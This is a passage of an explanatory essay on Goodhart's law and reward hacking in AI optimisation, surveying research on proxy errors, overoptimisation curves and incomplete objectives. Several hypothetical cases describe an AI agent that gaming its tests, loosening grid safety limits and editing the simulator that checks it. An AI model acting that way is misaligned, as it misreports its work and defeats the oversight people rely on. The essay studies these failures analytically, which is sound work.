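The result undermines a common safeguard, though "catastrophic" is a strong word for ending up no better off than at the start. AI developers often penalise a model for moving too far, in KL divergence, from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score, however high, while barely moving. It gives ordinary answers nearly all the time and, very rarely, an answer that is mistakenly given an enormous score. An answer that scores a million raises the average by one if it appears about once in a million times, and under a heavy tail such answers were not much rarer than that to begin with.

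El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work through more combinations of goal and error. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential curve, the goal rises and then stays level, which is the weak form. If the errors follow a power law, under which doubling the size of a large error makes it rarer only by some fixed factor, the goal rises and then drops back to where it started. But if the goal has a much heavier tail than the error, the measure stays excellent however hard the selection, because a few stories are so much better than the rest that they get most of the extreme scores.

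Among the top scorers, the measure and the goal can even be negatively correlated. This can happen when errors in the measure follow a power law, because errors that exceed a higher threshold then tend to exceed it by more. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high cut-off, so it tends to score further above that cut-off.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors are like this. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, the rule allows selecting no fewer than the top 49 per cent. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is very cautious. It would forbid almost any selection in the table above, where the correlation is 0.71, even though picking the best of a hundred helps there. Still, it shows that even a correlation most social scientists would consider very high gives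 little assurance that strong selection is safe.

In all these cases, selection at worst leaves people no better off than no selection. It can leave them worse off only if the errors depend on the value of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero at every level of the goal but has its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest. The most extreme scores then come from the worst options, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection gets harder. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies the same classification without assuming that error and goal are independent.

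To check whether real errors have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested two open *reward models*, which are AI models that score answers as a stand-in for human judgement. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with extremely high scores and found only modest ones. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but it doesn't rule out errors that depend on the kind of answer, which seem to have caused more trouble in experiments.

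### The four variants of Goodhart's law

In the example, the error is only noise. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can break its link with the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Selecting on a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, because statistical reasoning can correct for it. Both are right, since nobody can remove the gap, but anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the scores. When the noise follows a bell curve, the gain is smaller than expected, which is not a new kind of harm. When the noise is heavy-tailed, even this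 variant can turn into a reversal (see the table).

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the measure was always too simple. A straight line may fit ordinary cases well, but the terms it leaves out become important far from them. In other cases, the world itself works differently at the extremes. For example, a gauge may read too low when the wind exceeds what it was built for, which changes the link between measured wind and damage. Extremal Goodhart can easily produce new kinds of harm, because a weak optimiser stays among the ordinary cases where the measure works, while a stronger one leaves them. *Embedded Agency* adds that the change can be sharp as a system is scaled up, which makes it harder to anticipate.

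*Causal* Goodhart requires somebody to intervene in the world rather than choose among existing options. An engineer who knows that a site is windy may fill it with windmills, and enough windmills will slow the wind. A teacher who drills pupils in exam technique raises their marks more than their knowledge, and one who changes the marks directly doesn't improve their knowledge at all. Here new harm depends less on how much the optimiser searches than on what it can alter, such as whether a teacher has access to the mark book.

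In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people with their own goals break the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they treat as possibly legend, in which British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and there were eventually more cobras than before. That would be a new kind of harm in two ways, because the reward had the opposite of its intended effect and because people exploited it strategically. More optimisation makes this more likely, since breeding snakes may be worthwhile for a generous reward but not for a token one. Campbell's examples of teaching to the test are also adversarial Goodhart.

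So the extremal, causal and adversarial variants can all produce new kinds of harm, but ordinary noise can do so only if it is heavy-tailed. The variants often occur together, and a feed that ranks by clicks may well be subject to all of them.

### The strong version and overfitting

In Strathern's wording, Goodhart's law is only that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has proposed a *strong version*, in which optimising a measure well makes the thing it stands for worse, often far worse than if nobody had tried to optimise the measure.

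The idea comes from *overfitting* in machine learning. A developer who wants a program to label photographs it has never seen has to train it on others whose labels are known, and uses its performance on these as a proxy. At first the program improves on both sets. Then it starts to learn quirks specific to the training photographs, and its performance on new ones stalls and often gets worse even as its training score continues to rise. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that schools that use standardised tests, and researchers who get a bonus for every publication, go through the same stages.

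The analogy explains well how a proxy can keep improving after it has stopped being useful, but the strong version is too sweeping as a law. In the bell-curve example, a million options give a better result than a thousand. Sohl-Dickstein also compares three models fitted to the same ten data points. The model with 4 adjustable numbers is too weak to hit every point and produces a smooth approximate curve. The one with 10 can just hit every point, but its curve swings wildly between them. The one with 10,000 hits every point and still produces a smooth curve. The model that is barely strong enough for the proxy task gives the worst result, so more power can sometimes undo the damage that a smaller increase did.

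### Measuring the rise and fall

In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the whole curve for language models. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. This model labelled which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

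The results fitted two simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score was

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The number α measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly it bends downwards later. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the first formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

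Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If a proxy gives its best results at n = 1,000, the whole gain would disappear only at an n of about 50 billion, because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. It is therefore quite hard to lose the whole gain under best-of-n. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer can reach that point more easily, since each training step starts from where the last one ended and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

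One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one a small proxy rated highest was a sponge. Among a hundred, it was a rambling description of a tornado, which the proxy rated far higher than the sponge and the gold model rated far lower. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model also rated slightly above the sponge. Averages over many questions gave much smoother curves. But the riddle also shows a limit of the experiment, because the gold model is itself only a proxy for people, most of whom would surely prefer the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out the gap between the gold model and people's preferences.

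Larger proxies and more training data made the fall in gold score gentler. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The fall came from more selection against the same proxy, and a more capable model did not exploit the proxy more, at least between these two sizes.

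Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length well past what readers want. Noise that follows a bell curve could not have caused the fall, because the gold score would then have kept rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial effects, because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

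The pattern doesn't depend on a separate reward model. Some later methods train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits those methods. Correcting for answer length did not remove the fall, so wordiness can't fully explain it. Developers can keep retraining the proxy on new judgements as the model changes. The formula predicts that doing this k times adds βd log k to the gain, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as slowing the problem with diminishing returns.

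### Where the fall begins

Fitted curves describe the fall but don't explain why it starts where it does. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) offer a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent everything an agent could do as a shape with flat sides, in which each point records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The true reward and the proxy are each a direction through this shape.

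A walker in a fenced field has the true goal of getting as far north as possible, but follows a compass that points 60 degrees east of north. In the open field, every step still takes the walker some way north. Then the walker reaches a straight fence running from north-west to south-east. Following the compass as closely as the fence allows now means turning south-east, so each further step loses ground. If the compass had been only 30 degrees off, the walker would have turned north-west along the same fence and got further north. The switch happens at 45 degrees, so a small difference in the accuracy of the proxy can determine whether the walker keeps gaining ground or starts losing it.

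A real problem has many constraints, and each one forces the optimisation to change direction. Karwowski and colleagues show that later changes tend to be sharper, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues. A fall is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small.

They tested this on agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids, using randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. That figure depends on which worlds and rewards they chose, so it doesn't indicate how often the fall occurs elsewhere, but it shows that a reversal is neither rare nor inevitable. They also devised a rule that stops the optimisation as soon as the true reward could begin to fall, given a limit on how far off the proxy might be. The rule prevented every fall but lost an average of between 10 and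 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the world, so a good deal of the optimisation beyond the guaranteed safe point was useful.

### More data and better judges

If proxies fail because they are inaccurate, making them more accurate should help. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that it does, but less than one might hope.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much further one can safely optimise with more data. Suppose people have made M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the model may move by a KL divergence of at most K. The largest possible gain in true reward then grows roughly as

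√(min(log M, K))

If the divergence K is much smaller than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the developer is wasting some of the data. If K is much larger, the data can no longer guide further optimisation, which may exploit the proxy's mistakes. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so doubling it requires squaring the number of comparisons. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to log n, this means n should grow at most in proportion to M.

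They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, choosing among up to 8,192 answers to each question. As they raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gold score closely followed a √(log M) curve, and a linear fit was far worse. This 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. Their theory treats the rewards as independent draws from a bell curve, so it covers the gentle cases better than the extremal ones.

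Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied AI judges that pick the better of two short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference judge on a fixed set of stories written by people. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the same reference judge rated the models trained with verdict-only judges as better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons.

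One writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, on a scale like that of chess ratings, then fell to 501 by the end of the main run. Training had raised its judge's accuracy from 60 to 83 per cent, but a writer trained by an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was ahead at that point, with a rating of 542. Larger judges helped, including judges larger than the writer they trained.

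The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. The reference judge is an AI model too, and a limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the main finding is what we would expect from the heavy-tail example. Accuracy on ordinary stories measures how often a judge is wrong about those stories, but a writer optimising against the judge will move towards the stories the judge gets most wrong.

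In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider the extreme case of an agent that is very good at achieving whatever outcome its objective ranks highest. They assume that most of the outcomes such an agent could bring about are much worse than the present state of the world. An agent that acts at random does no great harm, because it takes skill to bring about anything unusual. Their example is an untrained humanoid robot, which would fall over. A highly skilled agent with a faulty objective will reach those bad outcomes unless its designers have supplied an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The same objective gives valuable results if the agent's abilities are limited to the right degree.

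This result is worse than the heavy-tailed one, in which a language model's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and over-optimising returns it to the average quality of its earlier answers, which was presumably tolerable. In the setting of Marklund and colleagues, the agent ends up among outcomes that nobody would have reached by accident. Marklund and colleagues assume, but do not show, that most reachable outcomes are that bad, and how much the result should worry us depends on whether they are right. The result also applies only while the objective stays fixed, and designers who notice a problem in time can change the objective.

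### When stronger selection helps, stalls or reverses

The results so far fall into a few cases. They cover only what happens to the intended goal, not to things the objective leaves out altogether.

| Errors in the proxy | Effect of more selection on the value | New in kind? |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed and independent of the value | Keeps rising, but by less than the scores suggest | No |
| Exponential, with a limit on how high the value can go | Rises, then stays level | No |
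| Heavier-tailed than the value and independent of it | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Yes, a reversal |
| Largest for the worst options | Can fall below the unselected average | Yes, a reversal |
| Small for ordinary options, large for unusual ones | Rises, and often falls once selection reaches the unusual options | Yes, if it falls |

The fourth line of the continuity argument, that pursuing the same goal harder has the same kinds of effects, is true in the top two rows and false in the others. The argument's defenders therefore need to address the errors before relying on that line. Because the line is true in some cases, critics can't assume that a stronger optimiser must eventually do harm.

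The bottom row looks the most plausible for social media feeds. Engineers fit their predictions to posts that users have already seen, and a stronger feed can pick out posts and sequences of posts that were rare in that data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suspect that feedback between a feed and its users produces heavy-tailed errors, though their evidence is a toy model. They generated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm and rated each with a measure that correlated at 0.8 with the goal but underestimated how habit-forming the content was. The version that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but 986 on the goal, where the best available score was 56,539.

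To find out which row applies to a real system, someone has to measure the value of the options that score highest on the proxy, and do it again whenever the system starts to search more widely. Checking the proxy on a random sample of options isn't enough, because the rows can look identical there.

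## What happens to things the goal leaves out

Even an error-free measure can lead an optimiser to do harm if it covers only one of several things people care about. This can happen whenever those things compete for the same limited time, money or attention.

### Idle hours first, then everyone else's

Suppose the staff of a small news website have ten hours to work each day. They spend *a* hours making stories attractive and *b* hours checking facts, and any remaining hours are idle. Readers get nothing from a story that is unopened or false, so let their welfare be √(ab). The owner rewards the manager only for *a*.

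| | *a* | *b* | Idle | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Weak optimiser | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Somewhat stronger | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Strongest | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weak optimiser puts the idle hours to work, which quadruples the owner's measure and doubles readers' welfare. A stronger optimiser also uses the fact-checkers' hours, which raises the measure by only another quarter and reduces readers' welfare to zero.

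The manager uses the idle hours first because nobody objects, which makes them the easiest to get. The objective doesn't require this order, since an hour taken from checking raises *a* by just as much. A weak optimiser therefore leaves the checkers' hours alone only because it can't get them, so its results don't show that the objective is safe.

Readers' welfare starts to fall when an hour moved from checking to attraction would have helped them more if it had stayed in checking. This can happen some time after the slack runs out. If the website had begun with one hour on attraction, eight on checking and one idle, readers would have continued to benefit after the idle hour was used, as three more hours moved from checking to attraction, until the split was five and five.

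The owner's goal stays the same in this example, but the harm is new in kind by two of the tests. Pursuing the objective further starts to hurt readers instead of helping them, and it damages something that the weaker optimiser did not affect.

### Russell's warning about omitted variables

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the website Edge, that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He added that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

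The fuller passage, which the research group AI Impacts reproduces, begins with the premises that human values are very difficult to pin down and that a sufficiently capable system will try to acquire physical and computational resources because they help with its task. The second premise helps explain why the omitted variables would change. If checking facts used nothing that the manager wanted, the manager would have no reason to interfere with it.

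Two online essays question the claim. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that a system will probably push variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty is a reason to hold something back, and a manager who can't predict tomorrow's workload may keep an hour spare. But uncertainty does little to protect the checkers, because a manager who is unsure how much an extra hour will raise the score will still move it if that helps on average.

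*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises the better objection that the claim is less obvious when the variables in the objective need only reach plausible values. If the owner asked for six hours of *a* instead of as many as possible, the manager could deliver them, leave the checkers alone and still have two hours idle. Even then, a manager who had to be almost certain of reaching six might take some of the checkers' time as insurance. Russell's "often" seems about right for objectives that a system pushes as high as it can, but too strong for modest targets.

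### When every incomplete goal ends badly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out the conditions under which leaving attributes out of an objective must do harm. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives a robot an objective that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L). The robot then changes the world gradually, within the constraint, and eventually maximises the objective.

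If this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its floor. Otherwise, the robot could still score higher by lowering a missing attribute slightly and using the room this frees to raise one that is in the objective, so the process would not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this need not be bad, since a floor might be quite comfortable.

Their main theorem identifies when optimising an incomplete objective is bad. It requires that, for every level of utility, however low, the set of possible states of the world at least that good is *compact*. Here, this means roughly that going too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, any incomplete objective that rewards more of each attribute it includes will eventually push utility below any chosen level, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough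 floor. If it doesn't hold, at least one incomplete objective can avoid this outcome.

The condition holds under fairly ordinary assumptions, for example if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to cost, the cost of raising one never approaches zero, and people value further increases in an attribute less and less as they get more of it. The choice of algorithm makes no difference. But the theorem describes only where the process ends, not how soon the decline begins.

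Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

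Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and with diversity and well-being at 7. The two attributes in each pair stay equal, and none can go below zero. Total utility starts at 16, peaks at 20 when all four attributes reach 5, and is back to 16 by the time revenue and quality reach 7. Revenue and quality can then rise only about 1 per cent more, to 7.07, but this last gain reduces diversity and well-being from 1 to 0 and the total to 14.1. The numbers are invented, so we can't use them to judge whether any real feed has passed its peak, but they show how the final stretch of optimisation can do the most harm relative to what it adds.

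Cross and colleagues found conditions under which an objective can be catastrophic even if it responds to every attribute, when it is simpler than what people really value. They discuss a 2026 review in which Neth objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only objectives that omit attributes entirely, although a designer could use this simpler kind instead.

The website shows how both could be right, because an attribute's protection depends on how steeply the reward falls as the attribute runs out. If the owner rewards 0.9*a* + 0.1*b*, an hour of checking always adds less to the reward than an hour of attraction, so the strongest optimiser still abandons checking. If the owner instead rewards *a*^0.9 × *b*^0.1, checking adds more to the reward as it gets scarcer, so the optimiser stops at nine hours of attraction and one of checking. Welfare is then 3, which is below the best possible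 but above where readers started.

### If the omitted things don't compete

These results depend on scarcity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that increasing any attribute leaves less room to increase the others, which they treat as a physical limit. For a feed, the assumption is convincing for content diversity, since two posts can't occupy the same place on a screen. It is less clear for community well-being, which takes up no space and might rise or fall with advertising revenue, depending on how the company earns it.

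Economists have studied the same question in contracts. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises their distinction between substitute tasks, where effort on one makes the other harder, and complementary tasks, where it makes the other easier. If checking a story also turned up the details that made it attractive, the manager would keep some checkers even if the manager didn't care about the truth. An optimiser can preserve something its objective omits, but only as much of it as helps it meet that objective.

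*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI agent that divides its effort among many qualities of its work, only some of which an evaluator measures. The model assumes a fixed budget of effort, although the supply might grow. It builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people move their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang's agent gives some weight to what its designers want and some to its score. They prove that it never puts more effort into the unmeasured qualities than would be ideal, and usually puts in less, and that the overall result is always worse than the best possible.

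That is a weaker conclusion than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, because an outcome can fall short of the ideal without doing damage. Suppose each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then divides its effort in the same proportions whatever its total budget. If a tenth goes to an unmeasured quality, doubling the budget doubles the effort spent on that quality, and people are better off in every respect. Extra capability is harmful in this setting only if it shifts the proportions.

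Wang and Huang argue that as agents get more tools, evaluation covers a smaller share of the qualities that matter. Each tool adds one quality to check, whether the agent uses it properly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, ten tools create 55 qualities and a hundred create 5,050. An evaluator who runs five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55, or 91 per cent, but only 500 of the 5,050, or about 10 per cent. The argument assumes that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, and that no single check can cover many pairs. The second assumption is doubtful, since a test of the finished work often catches mistakes in many of its parts.

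### Correcting the goal along the way

Designers usually keep supervising a robot after they set its objective, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask what a supervised robot can achieve. They consider two changes to its work.

One solution is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute at its current level. Any gain in the objective is then a gain for people too. In the website example, this rule would stop the manager at eight hours and two, with welfare at 4. But the robot would have to avoid disturbing things its designers never listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard.

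The other is to let people replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the objective before anyone can intervene. Only switching it off immediately is certain to avoid a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it may still sacrifice an omitted attribute but puts all the resources this frees into the objective.

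People can then choose what to reward by *sensitivity*, the utility they gain from an attribute per unit of scarce room it uses. If the objective contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, pursuing it is certain to help, at least at first. When the website has eight hours on attraction and two on checking, one more hour of checking is worth about four times as much to readers as one more hour of attraction, so the owner should start rewarding checking (*b*). The gap narrows as hours move to checking and closes at five hours each, where welfare is 5, the most that ten hours can produce.

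With more attributes, this procedure can fall short of the best state, because it stops once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. Combining the two changes solves this. If people repeatedly let the robot trade the least sensitive attributes for the most sensitive ones while it holds all other attributes fixed, the process converges on the best state.

This works only if the robot does not change the world too much between one correction and the next. If the manager can move only one hour between the owner's visits, the owner has time to stop at five and five. A manager who can move all ten hours between visits can switch the website from ten and nothing to nothing and ten, so welfare is zero every time the owner arrives, even though the owner is just as attentive and visits just as often. More optimisation power defeats a safeguard that used to work, which is another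 of the tests for a harm that is new in kind.

### Goals that judge only the outcome

Designers could in principle read through Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's list of attributes and notice what they had missed. Marklund and colleagues consider objectives that score entire outcomes, of which there may be far too many to list. They call such an objective *consequentialist* because it judges only what happens, not how the agent brought it about. The alternative is to judge the actions themselves, as when developers train an AI system to imitate what people do. Outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but for the same reason the designer can't rule out the methods in advance.

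Their definition of catastrophe relies on two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the most that people can expect from an agent that knows nothing about its environment or their wishes. Such an agent is useless but harmless, so this is roughly the value of carrying on as before. The *primordial value* is the most that people can expect when a highly capable agent maximises an objective that contains no information about their wishes. This value is far lower if, as the definition assumes, most of the outcomes a capable agent could bring about are bad. A safety threshold is set between the two baselines, and anything below it counts as catastrophic. A catastrophe in this sense is worse than carrying on as before, but how much worse depends on where the threshold is set.

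The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The contemporary value is that of the grid as people run it today. An agent that does nothing leaves this value unchanged, and one that acts at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted. In the example, a very capable agent has the objective of reducing outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent reduces outages by loosening the limits. It also edits the simulator so that the code continues to pass. By these measures the grid is more reliable than ever, but it is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

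Like the hours of fact-checking, the safety margin was left out of the objective, and the agent can give it up to gain something that was included. The case is hypothetical, though Marklund and colleagues compare the edited simulator to recent reports of agents that modified the tests of their own code. They agree that designers can forbid any particular trick they know about, but worry that there are too many possible tricks to find and forbid beforehand.

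### How much a safe goal has to contain

Marklund and colleagues turn this concern into a lower bound on how much information about people's wishes a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*T*, *B*)

*T* is the safety threshold, and *B* is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. *D* is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *T* and one that lands heads with probability *B*, so it grows as good outcomes become rarer among those a misdirected agent would reach. The remaining term, *p*, is a capable agent's chance of deliberately bringing about the single outcome that is easiest for it to achieve, averaged over all the environments it might face.

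Dividing by *p* makes the bound large. A designer who doesn't know which outcomes will be possible has to provide enough information to pick a good one in every case. Similarly, someone recommending a restaurant to a friend needs to know only one good restaurant, but if the friend might end up in any of a thousand towns, the person recommending needs to know a good one in each.

If *T* is 0.5 and *B* is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If *p* is also one in a million, a safe objective needs at least 4 million bits. That is only half a megabyte, but a person picking the better of two answers conveys at most one bit, so it would take at least 4 million choices, or 4 billion if *p* is one in a billion. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 choices in their experiment.

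For the grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures. A complete description of one possible future might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of futures. This probably overstates the difficulty, because D depends on how rare acceptable futures are, not on how much detail each one contains. If one future in a thousand is acceptable, identifying one takes about 10 bits. A reward model built on a language model also draws on an enormous amount of human writing, though it is unclear how much of that is information about what people want.

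The bound also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others. This is plainly false in ordinary life, since someone who hates a blackout on Monday will hate one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, in which outcomes are grouped so that those in the same group have the same value and the groups are independent of each other. The formula stays the same, except that *p* becomes the chance of reaching the easiest group instead of the easiest single outcome.

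Marklund and colleagues argue that this change may help very little. If actions have fully predictable results and all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, reaching the group is no easier than reaching one of its members. But this argument depends heavily on the outcomes being attainable in the same circumstances. "The lights stay on and nobody touches the safety limits" describes a vast group of futures, and a competent agent could surely reach one of them in almost any circumstances, even if it couldn't reach a particular one. With *p* close to 1, the minimum in the example above drops from 4 million bits to about 4. The theorem is alarming if good futures are scattered at random among bad ones, but much less so if they form a few broad groups that an agent can learn to recognise. Marklund and colleagues describe their version of grouping as extreme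 and leave other versions to later work.

### Between useless and catastrophic

Their third theorem, which they call *Goldilocks' law*, is more hopeful. The agent now maximises its objective minus a penalty, measured in KL divergence, for moving away from the best policies it could have chosen in ignorance. The weight on the objective is the optimisation pressure. However little information designers can provide, some objective combined with some amount of pressure does better than the contemporary value, as long as some of the starting policies are really better than others.

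The proof uses an objective that is mostly random noise with a weak signal of what people want. With no optimisation pressure, the agent ignores the objective and follows the starting policies. As the pressure begins to rise, the noise at first has no effect on average, but the signal shifts the agent slightly towards better policies, so a little pressure is an improvement. Under great pressure, the same objective leads to catastrophe if the conditions of the earlier theorem hold. The right amount of pressure is therefore better than either extreme, as in the website example, where welfare is 2 without optimisation, 4 with a little and 0 with a lot.

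Still, this result is fairly modest. It shows that a suitable objective exists, but not that a company has chosen one, and the improvement may be tiny. It also doesn't identify the best amount of pressure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward changes direction at most once as developers increase the pressure on a proxy. Where this applies, developers who see the true reward start to fall have no reason to expect more pressure to reverse the decline.

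Marklund and colleagues also assume that designers specify the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. This causes much of the difficulty, because the designer has to plan for every town at once. If people can instead watch the agent, answer its questions and revise the objective, they need to judge only the outcomes that become possible. Marklund and colleagues accept that this would reduce the burden, but say it is an open question under what conditions it averts catastrophe. Their theorems also don't apply directly to systems that are frozen after training, as companies often do before release, because a frozen system is not explicitly maximising anything. Some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were.

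Correcting an agent during use probably solves the problem the theorem raises if people can see what is really happening. In the grid example they can't, because the operators would use simulation results to decide whether to intervene, and the agent has edited the simulator. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some threshold of capability, agents not only exploit gaps in an evaluation but also start to degrade the evaluation itself, though they offer only a partial analysis in support. If they are right, regular inspections would work well for weaker agents but give false reassurance about stronger ones.

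## When a stronger optimiser switches to a different strategy

An agent that tampers with its own tests is doing something different from one that does its job badly. As an optimiser gets stronger, it can switch abruptly from honest work to tampering, even though its objective stays the same. It picks whichever strategy scores higher, and that can depend on its skill.

Suppose a programming agent can pass its tests either by writing software that works or by gaming the tests. With skill *k*, it scores 40 + *k* for working software and 3*k* for gaming.

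| Skill | Score for working software | Score for gaming the tests | Agent's choice | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 30 | Software | 50 |
| 19 | 59 | 57 | Software | 59 |
| 21 | 61 | 63 | Gaming | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 90 | Gaming | 0 |

Between skill 19 and skill 21, the agent's score rises from 59 to 63 while the value of its work falls from 59 to 0. A manager who watched only the score would see steady progress, as would one who measured the value at every level up to 19. Neither would have a reason to expect the drop. The weaker agents could also have gamed the tests, but doing so would not have raised their scores.

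A weak search may also never find the better-scoring strategy. If one attempt in 10,000 finds it, an agent that makes 100 attempts has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, while an agent that makes 50,000 has a 99 per cent chance.

More skill doesn't always bring an agent closer to switching. If better training raised the score for working software to 60 + *k*, gaming wouldn't score higher until skill passed 30. The switch depends on how quickly each strategy improves, so anyone claiming that stronger agents cheat more has to consider both rates.

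### Nine faulty objectives

In 2022 Pan and colleagues looked for such switches in four simulations. In the first, a neural network controls some of the cars on a road, and the others drive as people do. In the second, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules each day in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and receives test results but not the true number of infections. The third is the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane over a river, and the fourth is a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin.

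The researchers wrote a true reward for each simulation and then nine faulty versions. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced one quantity with a similar one, such as journey time with speed, or measured the right thing in only part of the system. The researchers trained networks on the faulty versions and scored the networks on the true reward.

| Simulation | Fault in the objective | Did the true reward fall? | Suddenly? |
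|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
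| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

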